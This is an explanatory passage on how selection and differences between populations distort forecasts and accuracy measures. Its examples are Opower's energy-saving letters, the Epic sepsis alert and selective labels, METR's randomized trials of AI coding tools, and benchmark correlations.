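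Allcott had detailed data on households at the first ten sites and average characteristics for the later ones. He started with twelve household characteristics and kept the four that clearly changed the effect of the letters at the first ten sites: electricity use compared with neighbours, electric heating, having a pool, and floor area. He then used two methods to adjust the forecast for these characteristics.

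| | Average saving at the 101 later sites |
|---|---|
| Actual result | 1.26% |
| Forecast without adjustment | 1.67% |
| Forecast after reweighting households | 1.66% |
| Forecast assuming straight-line relationships | 1.92% |

Reweighting removed almost none of the error, and the straight-line method increased it by about 60%. In a nationwide programme, the adjusted forecasts would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million at retail electricity prices. The straight-line forecast rose mainly because homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others and were more than twice as common at the later sites. Adjusting for electric heating was reasonable, but other differences lowered savings at the later sites by more than electric heating raised them.

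Environmentalism was probably one of these differences. The household data included local income, education and hybrid car ownership, but none clearly predicted which households saved more within the first ten sites, so the adjustment did not include them. Across utilities, however, a combined measure of income and environmentalism did predict larger savings.

Voting patterns may explain why the results across utilities differed from those across neighbourhoods. Across American counties, areas that vote Democratic tend to have higher incomes and more education. Among the neighbourhoods in Opower's early trials, Democratic areas tended to be poorer and more urban, with more renters. A higher Democratic vote share was therefore associated with larger savings across utilities but often with smaller savings across neighbourhoods. Vote share was a proxy for different characteristics in different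 places, as language skills were in the New York example.

In a selection diagram for Opower, S would point to local environmentalism and the utility's ownership, both of which probably affect energy savings. Adjusting for household characteristics blocked neither path, so the first condition was not met.

The early and later sites also overlapped poorly, although this was hard to see from the household data. Average electricity use and floor area were similar in both groups. But when Allcott compared the utilities' own characteristics, 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the range covered by the first ten, and the forecasts for those 61 had larger errors.

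Allcott had only averages for the later households, but limited data were probably not the main reason for the failure. He checked this by predicting each of the first ten sites, for which he had complete household records, from the other nine. Forecasts without any adjustment for household characteristics missed by 0.33 percentage points on average, compared with 0.46 for the straight-line adjustment and 0.43 for a more flexible version. Ten sites are too few to show that adjustment generally makes forecasts worse.

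Data on the utilities explained somewhat more of the decline. Across all 111 sites, savings were about 0.17 percentage points smaller for each year later that a site started. Accounting for the utilities' characteristics reduced this to 0.12, a drop of just under a third. Allcott suspects that unrecorded differences between sites account for much of the rest, but something that changed everywhere over those years, such as more efficient lighting, could also have contributed. Under either explanation, households with the same recorded characteristics responded differently at early and late sites, which violates the third condition.

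### Newer tests of adjustment

Psychologists have since run the same experiments at many sites, which lets researchers check how well results from one site predict those at another. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used 680 studies from 65 sites in two of these projects. For each pair of sites, they took the result from one and adjusted it for differences in participants' age, gender, education, income, political views and other characteristics. They then checked whether the result at the other site fell within the predicted range.

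The adjusted 95% ranges contained the new result less than 95% of the time. They sometimes did worse than ranges calculated as if the sites did not differ, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment did not reliably bring the forecast closer to the new result. Jin and colleagues also cite work on welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation between sites.

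Adjustment has done better in some tests. Kern and colleagues (2016) found that adjusted forecasts in another multi-site study were right on average, though large errors at individual sites could have cancelled out. The errors in the Opower forecasts did not cancel out, because most of the later sites saved less than forecast.

Jin and colleagues used the recorded characteristics differently, to measure how much the participants at two sites differed. They compared this, on a common scale, with the difference in results that the adjustment left unexplained, which was usually smaller. A forecaster can therefore use the visible differences between two groups of participants to judge how wide the predicted range should be. Ranges built this way contained the new results about as often as they should and were much narrower than ranges based on worst-case assumptions.

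They warn that this pattern may not hold outside projects where every laboratory tries to follow the same procedure and the remaining differences are small and haphazard. Their counterexample is a study of university students followed by one of only middle-aged people. Opower's case looks more like that, because the early utilities differed from the later ones in a consistent direction.

### Choosing sites before the trials begin

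Researchers can avoid part of the problem by choosing trial sites at random from all the places where the programme might run. They don't need to know which characteristics matter to do this. Given how much savings varied between Opower's 111 sites, the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically differ from the overall average of 1.31% by about 0.13 percentage points. The estimate from the actual first ten was off by 0.36 percentage points.

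Adding more sites in the order they signed up reduced the error slowly. The error did not approach that of random sampling until only 10 to 30 of the 111 sites were left to add. Adjusting for utility characteristics eventually helped but was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites.

Even the full set of 111 sites was not representative of the country. If all large American utilities matched the sites' average saving, predicted first-year savings would be $1.80 billion, but adjusting for differences in the utilities' characteristics lowers the prediction to $1.45 billion.

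A random sample of sites is hard to get because sites can refuse to take part. In the 1980s, researchers evaluating the US government's job training programme approached 200 training sites, and only 16 agreed. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* describes a partial solution in which researchers sort sites into groups of similar ones, draw at random within each group, and replace any site that refuses with another from its group. This corrects for refusals only to the extent that the groups reflect sites' reasons for refusing.

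Other researchers prefer to choose sites deliberately. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) treats the choice as a standard mathematical problem, picking a fixed number of sites so that the remaining ones are as close as possible to a chosen site. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a method for limiting the worst error that could result from differences that worry researchers and that they can name in advance.

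Both approaches depend on having recorded the right characteristics, which was also the weak point of the Opower adjustment. *AExGym* (2024) reports a simulation in which researchers tested a programme at a few sites and predicted whether it would help or harm at the others. Choosing the test sites at random gave more correct predictions than a method based on their recorded characteristics.

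## A hospital sepsis alarm: accuracy among patients already under suspicion

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software, built the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff which patients are developing sepsis. The model uses data in a patient's electronic record, such as laboratory results and medication orders, to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The score later proved much more accurate after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis than before.

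Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one assigned at random has 0.5. An AUROC of 0.87 does not mean that 87% of alerts are correct or that the model catches 87% of cases.

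Epic reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found 0.63. They analysed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

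Part of the gap came from different definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore built a model to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

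Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model to their hospital. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUROC, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The 183 patients, who had sepsis but did not get antibiotics promptly, amount to one for every 38 patients with an alert.

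### Accuracy before doctors act

Doctors often start treating sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria for it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. (A blood culture looks for bacteria in the blood, and a high lactate level can be a sign of sepsis.) The researchers calculated the sepsis prediction model's accuracy several times, each time using only the scores up to a different point in the stay.

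| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% |

The model flagged 79% of patients with sepsis over the whole stay, but only 20% before any of the four orders was placed. Of these early alerts, 5% were correct. Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, staff would have done about as well by picking patients at random.

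An invented example shows how a score can look accurate without giving any warning. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures for 80 of the patients with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without it. A program gives everyone with an order a score of 10 and everyone else a score of 1. A patient with sepsis then outscores a patient without it in 72% of pairs and ties in 26%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. But the program has only copied the doctors' decisions. Before the orders, every patient has a score of 1 and the AUROC is 0.5. Afterwards, the 20 patients whose sepsis the doctors missed still have a score of 1.

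The Epic model used more than orders, but antibiotics were among its inputs. The target population for an early warning is patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis. Accuracy measured after suspicion begins does not show how well the model works for these patients.

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has other causes too. Earlier in a stay, the record contains less information and the patient may show fewer signs of illness. The method also uses only the highest score from each stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, which probably gave them many more chances of a high score than patients whom doctors began treating within hours. To account for such problems, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographic data and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. The comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. More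 than half of the Epic model's drop may therefore come from the harder task, and the rest from its greater reliance on what doctors had done. The Epic model gave no useful warning before treatment in these patients.

### Sepsis that nobody recorded

Even a test limited to early scores depends on doctors to say who had sepsis. The current international definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ damage together with a suspected infection. Researchers working from hospital records usually count an infection as suspected only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If nobody recognized a patient's sepsis, the researchers count that patient as not having it.

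This is the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is recorded only for people whom someone chose to test, treat or release. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data used to evaluate a new system then come from the same decisions the system is meant to improve. As with detection bias in the estrogen studies, the number of recorded cases depends on which patients doctors tested.

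In the invented hospital, the records would show sepsis only for the 80 sepsis patients who had a blood culture. The other 20, whom the copying program missed, would be counted with the 900 patients without sepsis, so the program's AUROC would rise from 0.85 to 0.95. A better program that identified those 20 patients would appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

### Lenient and strict judges

Courts have the same problem with bail. A judge who releases a defendant finds out whether that person commits another crime or fails to appear in court, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) and a related study led by Lakkaraju addressed this by comparing judges who differed in leniency. Courts had assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

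Suppose, with invented figures, that two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 commit another crime. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 144 do. An algorithm then picks, from the lenient judge's 900, the 100 it rates riskiest and would jail them. If 60 of those 100 committed another crime, 120 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm would therefore release as many defendants as the strict judge, but 120 of them would commit another crime instead of 144. Every outcome in the comparison is known because all of these defendants were actually released.

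*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that the two studies used this method, called contraction, to show that algorithms can do better than some judges. But contraction can't show what would have happened if the court had released the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. It therefore can't test an algorithm that would release some of them or more than 90% of all defendants.

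Researchers can try to fill in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. But *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) argues that judges probably also act on information missing from the records, so two defendants with similar records may pose different risks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some defendants may also be ineligible for bail. Researchers then have no released defendants of that kind to learn from, a problem known as a failure of overlap. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) tried five ways of filling in the outcomes and warns that all such methods depend on assumptions nobody can verify.

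A similar comparison might be possible for sepsis if patients reached doctors more or less at random and some doctors ordered cultures more readily than others. It would still provide no information about patients whom no doctor would test.

### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also switched to the Sepsis-3 definition. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

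In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that it depends less on doctors' suspicions than the original did at Michigan.

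Several kinds of selection remain. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. They acknowledge that they could count only sepsis that doctors eventually treated. Staff could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. But recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version arrived, so this probably had little effect.

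In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem by hiding the scores from staff. Across 198,494 visits to Massachusetts hospitals, the new version's AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and it did not fall when they counted only scores produced before staff ordered a culture or antibiotic. That result offers only limited reassurance, because they had dated the onset of Sepsis-3 to those same orders, so there were few later scores to remove.

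When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that accuracy did not drop significantly before doctors recognized sepsis. But a measure of the alerts' precision, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common, increased from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the patients left in the comparison were sicker, so some of the fall in AUROC may reflect the change in patients rather than the loss of clues from doctors.

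Measured accuracy also depends on whether the model is evaluated once per hospital stay or hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Using one score per stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86. When they checked each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC averaged 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

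They argue that the usual method makes the model look better than it is. For a patient with sepsis, it takes the highest score shortly before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis mostly went home within hours, so they had little time to trigger false alarms. But Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. The figure at Tufts may be lower partly because the model wasn't trained locally and the results were averaged hour by hour. Most sepsis there began early in the stay, and comparing patients within the same hour doesn't measure whether a model captures that pattern.

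A warning before the formal onset of sepsis can still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the Massachusetts study, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before onset.

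### Patient mix and the meaning of symptoms

An AUROC also depends on which patients are compared. In the Massachusetts study, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

This is spectrum bias, which occurs when a diagnostic method is tested on people who are easier or harder to tell apart than those it will be used on. Suppose a typical patient with sepsis outscores 95% of people who go home and 70% of other inpatients. If two thirds of the patients without sepsis go home, the same score has an AUROC of about 0.87 across all patients but 0.70 among inpatients alone. As with the pilots, a narrower range of people makes the same relationship look weaker.

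The same symptoms may also mean something different in another hospital. In the invented example below, a model uses one group of symptoms to predict sepsis, and each ward has 1,000 patients.

| | General ward | Intensive care | Cancer ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptoms | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Share of them with sepsis | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of other patients with sepsis | 2% | 2% | 2% |
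| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The AUROC is almost equally low in intensive care and on the cancer ward, but for different reasons. In intensive care, only the mix of patients has changed. A prediction of 20% for someone with the symptoms is still right, but the symptoms no longer separate patients well because nearly everyone has them. On the cancer ward, cancer treatment often causes the same symptoms, so a prediction of 20% is four times too high.

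The hospital could predict the model's accuracy in intensive care by reweighting the general ward's patients, because the transport conditions from the energy case hold there. Reweighting would fail for the cancer ward, where the hospital needs to retrain the model on local data. To tell whether reweighting would work, a hospital can check whether sepsis is equally common among patients with the same symptoms in both places. Selective labels can distort this test too, since a ward that orders cultures more readily will record more sepsis among patients with identical symptoms.

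Both problems could have affected the original model. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. The study found that the model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. These differences could make patients harder to tell apart, change what their symptoms mean, or both.

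Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested Epic's model in two public emergency departments in Houston. The model flagged only 14.7% of cases in the six hours before sepsis, and the median warning time was zero minutes. They suspected that the mainly Hispanic and Black patient population was an important reason for the poor results. But they also defined sepsis differently from Epic and did not report the model's accuracy separately by race, so their results can't isolate the effect of the population.

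### Whether alerts help patients

Hospitals want the alarm to improve treatment, but measures of accuracy do not show whether it does. In 2024, Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues by telling Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the original model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

The first figure comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that more attentive staff may have started recording milder cases. For example, if 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die, and staff then also record 50 mild cases of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alerts have saved no one.

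The evidence is mixed on whether alerts speed up antibiotic treatment. A randomized trial of an early warning system in an emergency department reported faster treatment, but another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement with the Epic model. An alert could speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, for instance by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the drug, so a model that gives the doctor no new information may still have some effect.

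A larger trial could randomize which patients' alerts staff see, then compare deaths among all patients, whether or not anyone recorded sepsis. This would avoid the selective labels problem, because hospitals record in-hospital deaths even when no doctor suspected an infection.

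## AI and programmers' speed: trials without the keenest users

A randomized trial of an AI tool needs people who will do some of their work without it. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, began two such trials with programmers in 2025. In the first, programmers took longer when they could use AI. In the second, they seemed to be faster with AI, but by then many programmers were unwilling to give it up for even half of their tasks, and METR concluded that the result was unreliable.

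### The first experiment

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models.

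The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI increased the time per task by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Every developer worked under both conditions, so the result can't come from a difference in skill between two groups.

Other trials had found large gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) contrasts METR's result with a laboratory experiment in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with AI. Both results could be correct, because METR's developers knew their projects well and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code. There was also moderate evidence that AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of task. Familiarity is therefore a likely effect modifier. Becker and colleagues warned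 against applying METR's result to developers in general.

The researchers also considered whether developers who relied heavily on AI had declined to take part. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not join another such study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.

### The second experiment

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong. Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. Together they provided data on more than 800 tasks.

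| | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means developers finished sooner with AI. Both intervals from the second experiment include zero. METR (2026) thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

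Readers have misreported the result in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts claiming that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR's wording may be to blame, since "a speedup of -18%" is easy to read as a slowdown.

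The change from +19% to −18% also does not measure how much AI improved over those months, because the second figure leaves out six of the original developers, and the tasks and pay changed along with the tools.

METR distrusted the data mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

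Measuring time had also become harder. By late 2025 many developers used coding agents, AI programs that carry out a task largely on their own. A developer who does something else while the agent works may struggle to say how long the first task took.

### Withheld and abandoned tasks

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference to the other 50, so it saves 25% of the total time. The developer submits all 50 tasks that AI doesn't speed up, but withholds 60% of those it does.

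| | All tasks | Submitted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves 50% | 50 | 20 |
| AI saves nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Average saving | 25% | 14% |

The trial has internal validity, because the developer withheld tasks before the coin toss, but its 14% holds only for the 70 submitted tasks.

If METR knew how many high-saving tasks the developer had withheld, it could reweight the results. Counting each of the 20 submitted high-saving tasks as 2.5 tasks would bring the average back to 25%, provided that the withheld tasks were similar. But if the developer had withheld all 50, the trial would have shown no saving, and reweighting could not have helped because there would have been no high-saving tasks to count more heavily. Reweighting also can't correct for developers who refuse to take part if nobody like them remains in the trial.

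Abandoning a task after the coin toss is more damaging, because it can bias the comparison even for the submitted tasks. Suppose AI has no effect on speed, and half of the tasks take 2 hours and half take 4. The coin toss puts ten tasks of each length in each group. Developers complete all 20 tasks in the AI group, which take 3 hours on average. In the other group, they give up on five of the long tasks because they dread doing them without AI. The 15 tasks they complete take 2 hours 40 minutes on average, so AI appears to make work take 12.5% longer.

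Completion is a collider here because it depends on both the coin toss and the length of the task. The bias can also go the other way. If developers instead skip five of the short tasks, perhaps because they find routine work too tedious without AI, the average in the no-AI group is 3 hours 20 minutes, and AI appears to save 10%. In the first experiment, METR adjusted for each developer's forecast of how long a task would take without AI. This removes the bias to the extent that developers foresaw which tasks would be long, but not the bias from abandoning tasks that proved unexpectedly hard.

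Accidental dropout was small and balanced in the first experiment. Developers failed to complete seven tasks assigned without AI and six with AI allowed, and those who completed everything showed a similar slowdown of 21%. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 other tasks, most often because the work turned out to be too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these and found no sign that the ban on AI was the reason. In the second experiment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of them, so that person's work with AI can be compared only with other people's work without it. METR judged this problem less severe than developers withholding tasks.

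### Is the result a lower bound?

METR argued that its figures are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers, because the missing tasks are the ones where the developers expected AI to help most. This assumes that the developers could identify those tasks. There is reason to doubt that, since the first group expected AI to save them a lot of time and it slowed them down. But a developer can overestimate the benefit on every task and still know which tasks benefit most.

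A blogger writing as TFD (2026) looked for evidence of this in the second experiment's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated that AI reduced completion times by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers' forecasts therefore seem somewhat informative. This supports METR's view, but only weakly, because TFD picked the one-hour cutoff partly to bring out a large difference and did not calculate how uncertain the estimates were.

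If the withheld tasks resembled the submitted ones, including them would not change the result much. Even if developers had withheld half of all their tasks, and AI would have saved 12% on each of those, the average saving would rise only from 6% to 9%. The true share was probably lower, since METR believes that only a minority of tasks were affected. Its figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks.

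TFD also tried a more extreme assumption, that many of the missing developers benefit about as much as the participant with the highest estimate, who was 25% faster with AI. This raised the overall figure to about 20%. TFD made this assumption to see how large the effect of selection might be and did not present 20% as a best guess.

A few tasks with unusually large savings could raise the average more. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks that AI could finish in 2 was describing a 90% time saving. If one task in five were like that and AI saved 6% on the others, the average saving would be about 23%. Nobody can check this with METR's data, because developers kept such tasks out of the trial.

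Other errors could make the published figures too high. Abandoned tasks and mistakes in reporting time can bias the comparison in either direction. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, or how much they tested and documented it, differed depending on whether they had used AI. Chance alone could account for the 4% saving among new developers, since the interval includes a slowdown of up to 9%. METR is probably right that withholding made AI look less useful, but the true savings could still be lower than 4% or 18%.

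### Which tasks should count

Even a trial without refusals would need a definition of a developer's normal work, and AI changes what developers choose to do. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes, at one hour per change. AI doubles the engineer's speed on code changes and makes no difference to documents.

With AI, the engineer finishes the old day's work in 6 hours instead of 8, which is 1.33 times as fast. But if the engineer still splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, the new day's work is four documents and eight code changes. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so by this measure the engineer is 1.5 times as fast. Both figures are right for their own set of tasks. The gap widens when AI makes some tasks much faster. In another of METR's examples, AI makes code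 changes five times as fast, and the two figures are 1.67 and 3.

METR shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of the engineer's work lies between the two figures. The figure for the old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI does well. The new tasks include things the engineer would never have bothered to do by hand, such as a convenient but inessential tool, so counting the hours saved on them overstates AI's value. The tasks in METR's own trials probably fell somewhere in between, because developers chose them knowing they might not be able to use AI.

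*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state which people, tasks and period a result covers, and what AI access they compared with what alternative. The second experiment's result would then apply to experienced open-source developers who agreed to do about half of the submitted work without AI for $50 an hour, on tasks they were willing to submit, with the tools of late 2025. This group is much narrower than "programmers" and leaves out the heaviest users of AI, who especially interest METR because it wants to know how much AI speeds up AI research.

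### Trials that keep the coin toss

METR has proposed several other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse and fewer tasks go missing. But a shorter experiment covers less of a developer's normal work, and the cost rises as AI improves. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, assigning it to be done without AI adds 18 hours of work, which would cost METR $2,700 at the original rate of pay.

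Randomizing developers instead of tasks would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks. It would also keep the two conditions from overlapping in time, as they can in the existing design when a developer works by hand on one task while a coding agent works on another. The guidelines advise researchers to choose a unit of randomization that prevents this kind of interference. However, everyone in the control group would have to give up AI completely, so more people would refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

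Three earlier experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company, randomized access to an AI assistant among 4,867 developers. Developers with access completed 26.08% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports that the researchers noted statistical uncertainty and differences between the three results. The assistant only suggested code completions, so developers in the control group gave up far less than they would today. The number of completed tasks can also rise because people divide the same work into smaller pieces, which is why METR measured the time spent on tasks defined in advance.

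Researchers can also give everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold tasks from the study. But *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs. Studies that let developers bring their own work tend to be small, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), which cites one with 19 participants and METR's with 16.

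*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026) describes a pilot of a fixed-task trial in which nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a language model further. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. But the trial measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, on a single task, and can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

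### Evidence without a control group

Records of ordinary work have the opposite selection problem from METR's trials, because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, by seven of its staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

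METR regards these figures as a rough upper bound. The model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and some of the work would not have been done without AI. One staff member reviewed eight code changes and found that 3.5 of them, about 47% of the estimated time, were work they would otherwise have skipped. Using AI for only part of the day also lowers the overall gain. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done that day.

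Epoch AI, a research group that used a version of this method on the developers of OpenAI's Codex, similarly warns that some of the developers' code would have been too expensive to write without AI. We also can't combine the trial and the transcripts into a useful range for the true effect, because they cover different people and tasks, and a range from a 4% saving to a thirteenfold speed-up is too wide to be very informative.

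Surveys are cheaper and can include people who would never join a control group. METR (2026) questioned 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The first experiment also showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. METR's own staff, who knew about that experiment, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

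Company records cover far more people than any of METR's studies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared how work changed at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but firms chose when to adopt it, so the comparison is reliable only if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton found that AI made coding more productive but that the firms' software output did not rise as much. With coding agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. An experiment that measures only how quickly each developer finishes a task would miss much of this delay, because it falls on other people.

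## Language-model benchmarks: comparisons among models of similar strength

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. It is usually a substitute for something harder to measure, such as how useful people find a model's answers or how safely it behaves. To check the substitute, researchers score several models on both measures and calculate the correlation. The correlation depends heavily on which models they include. The two scores can correlate almost perfectly across weak and strong models but barely correlate among the strongest few, which are usually the ones developers and buyers have to choose between.

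### Why the correlation falls

The formula from the pilot study applies to models as well as to people. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with users' ratings across a wide range of models. A researcher then keeps only models with similar benchmark scores, so that the standard deviation of the scores is a quarter of what it was. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.25, the formula gives

r′ = (0.9 × 0.25) ÷ √(0.19 + 0.81 × 0.0625) ≈ 0.46

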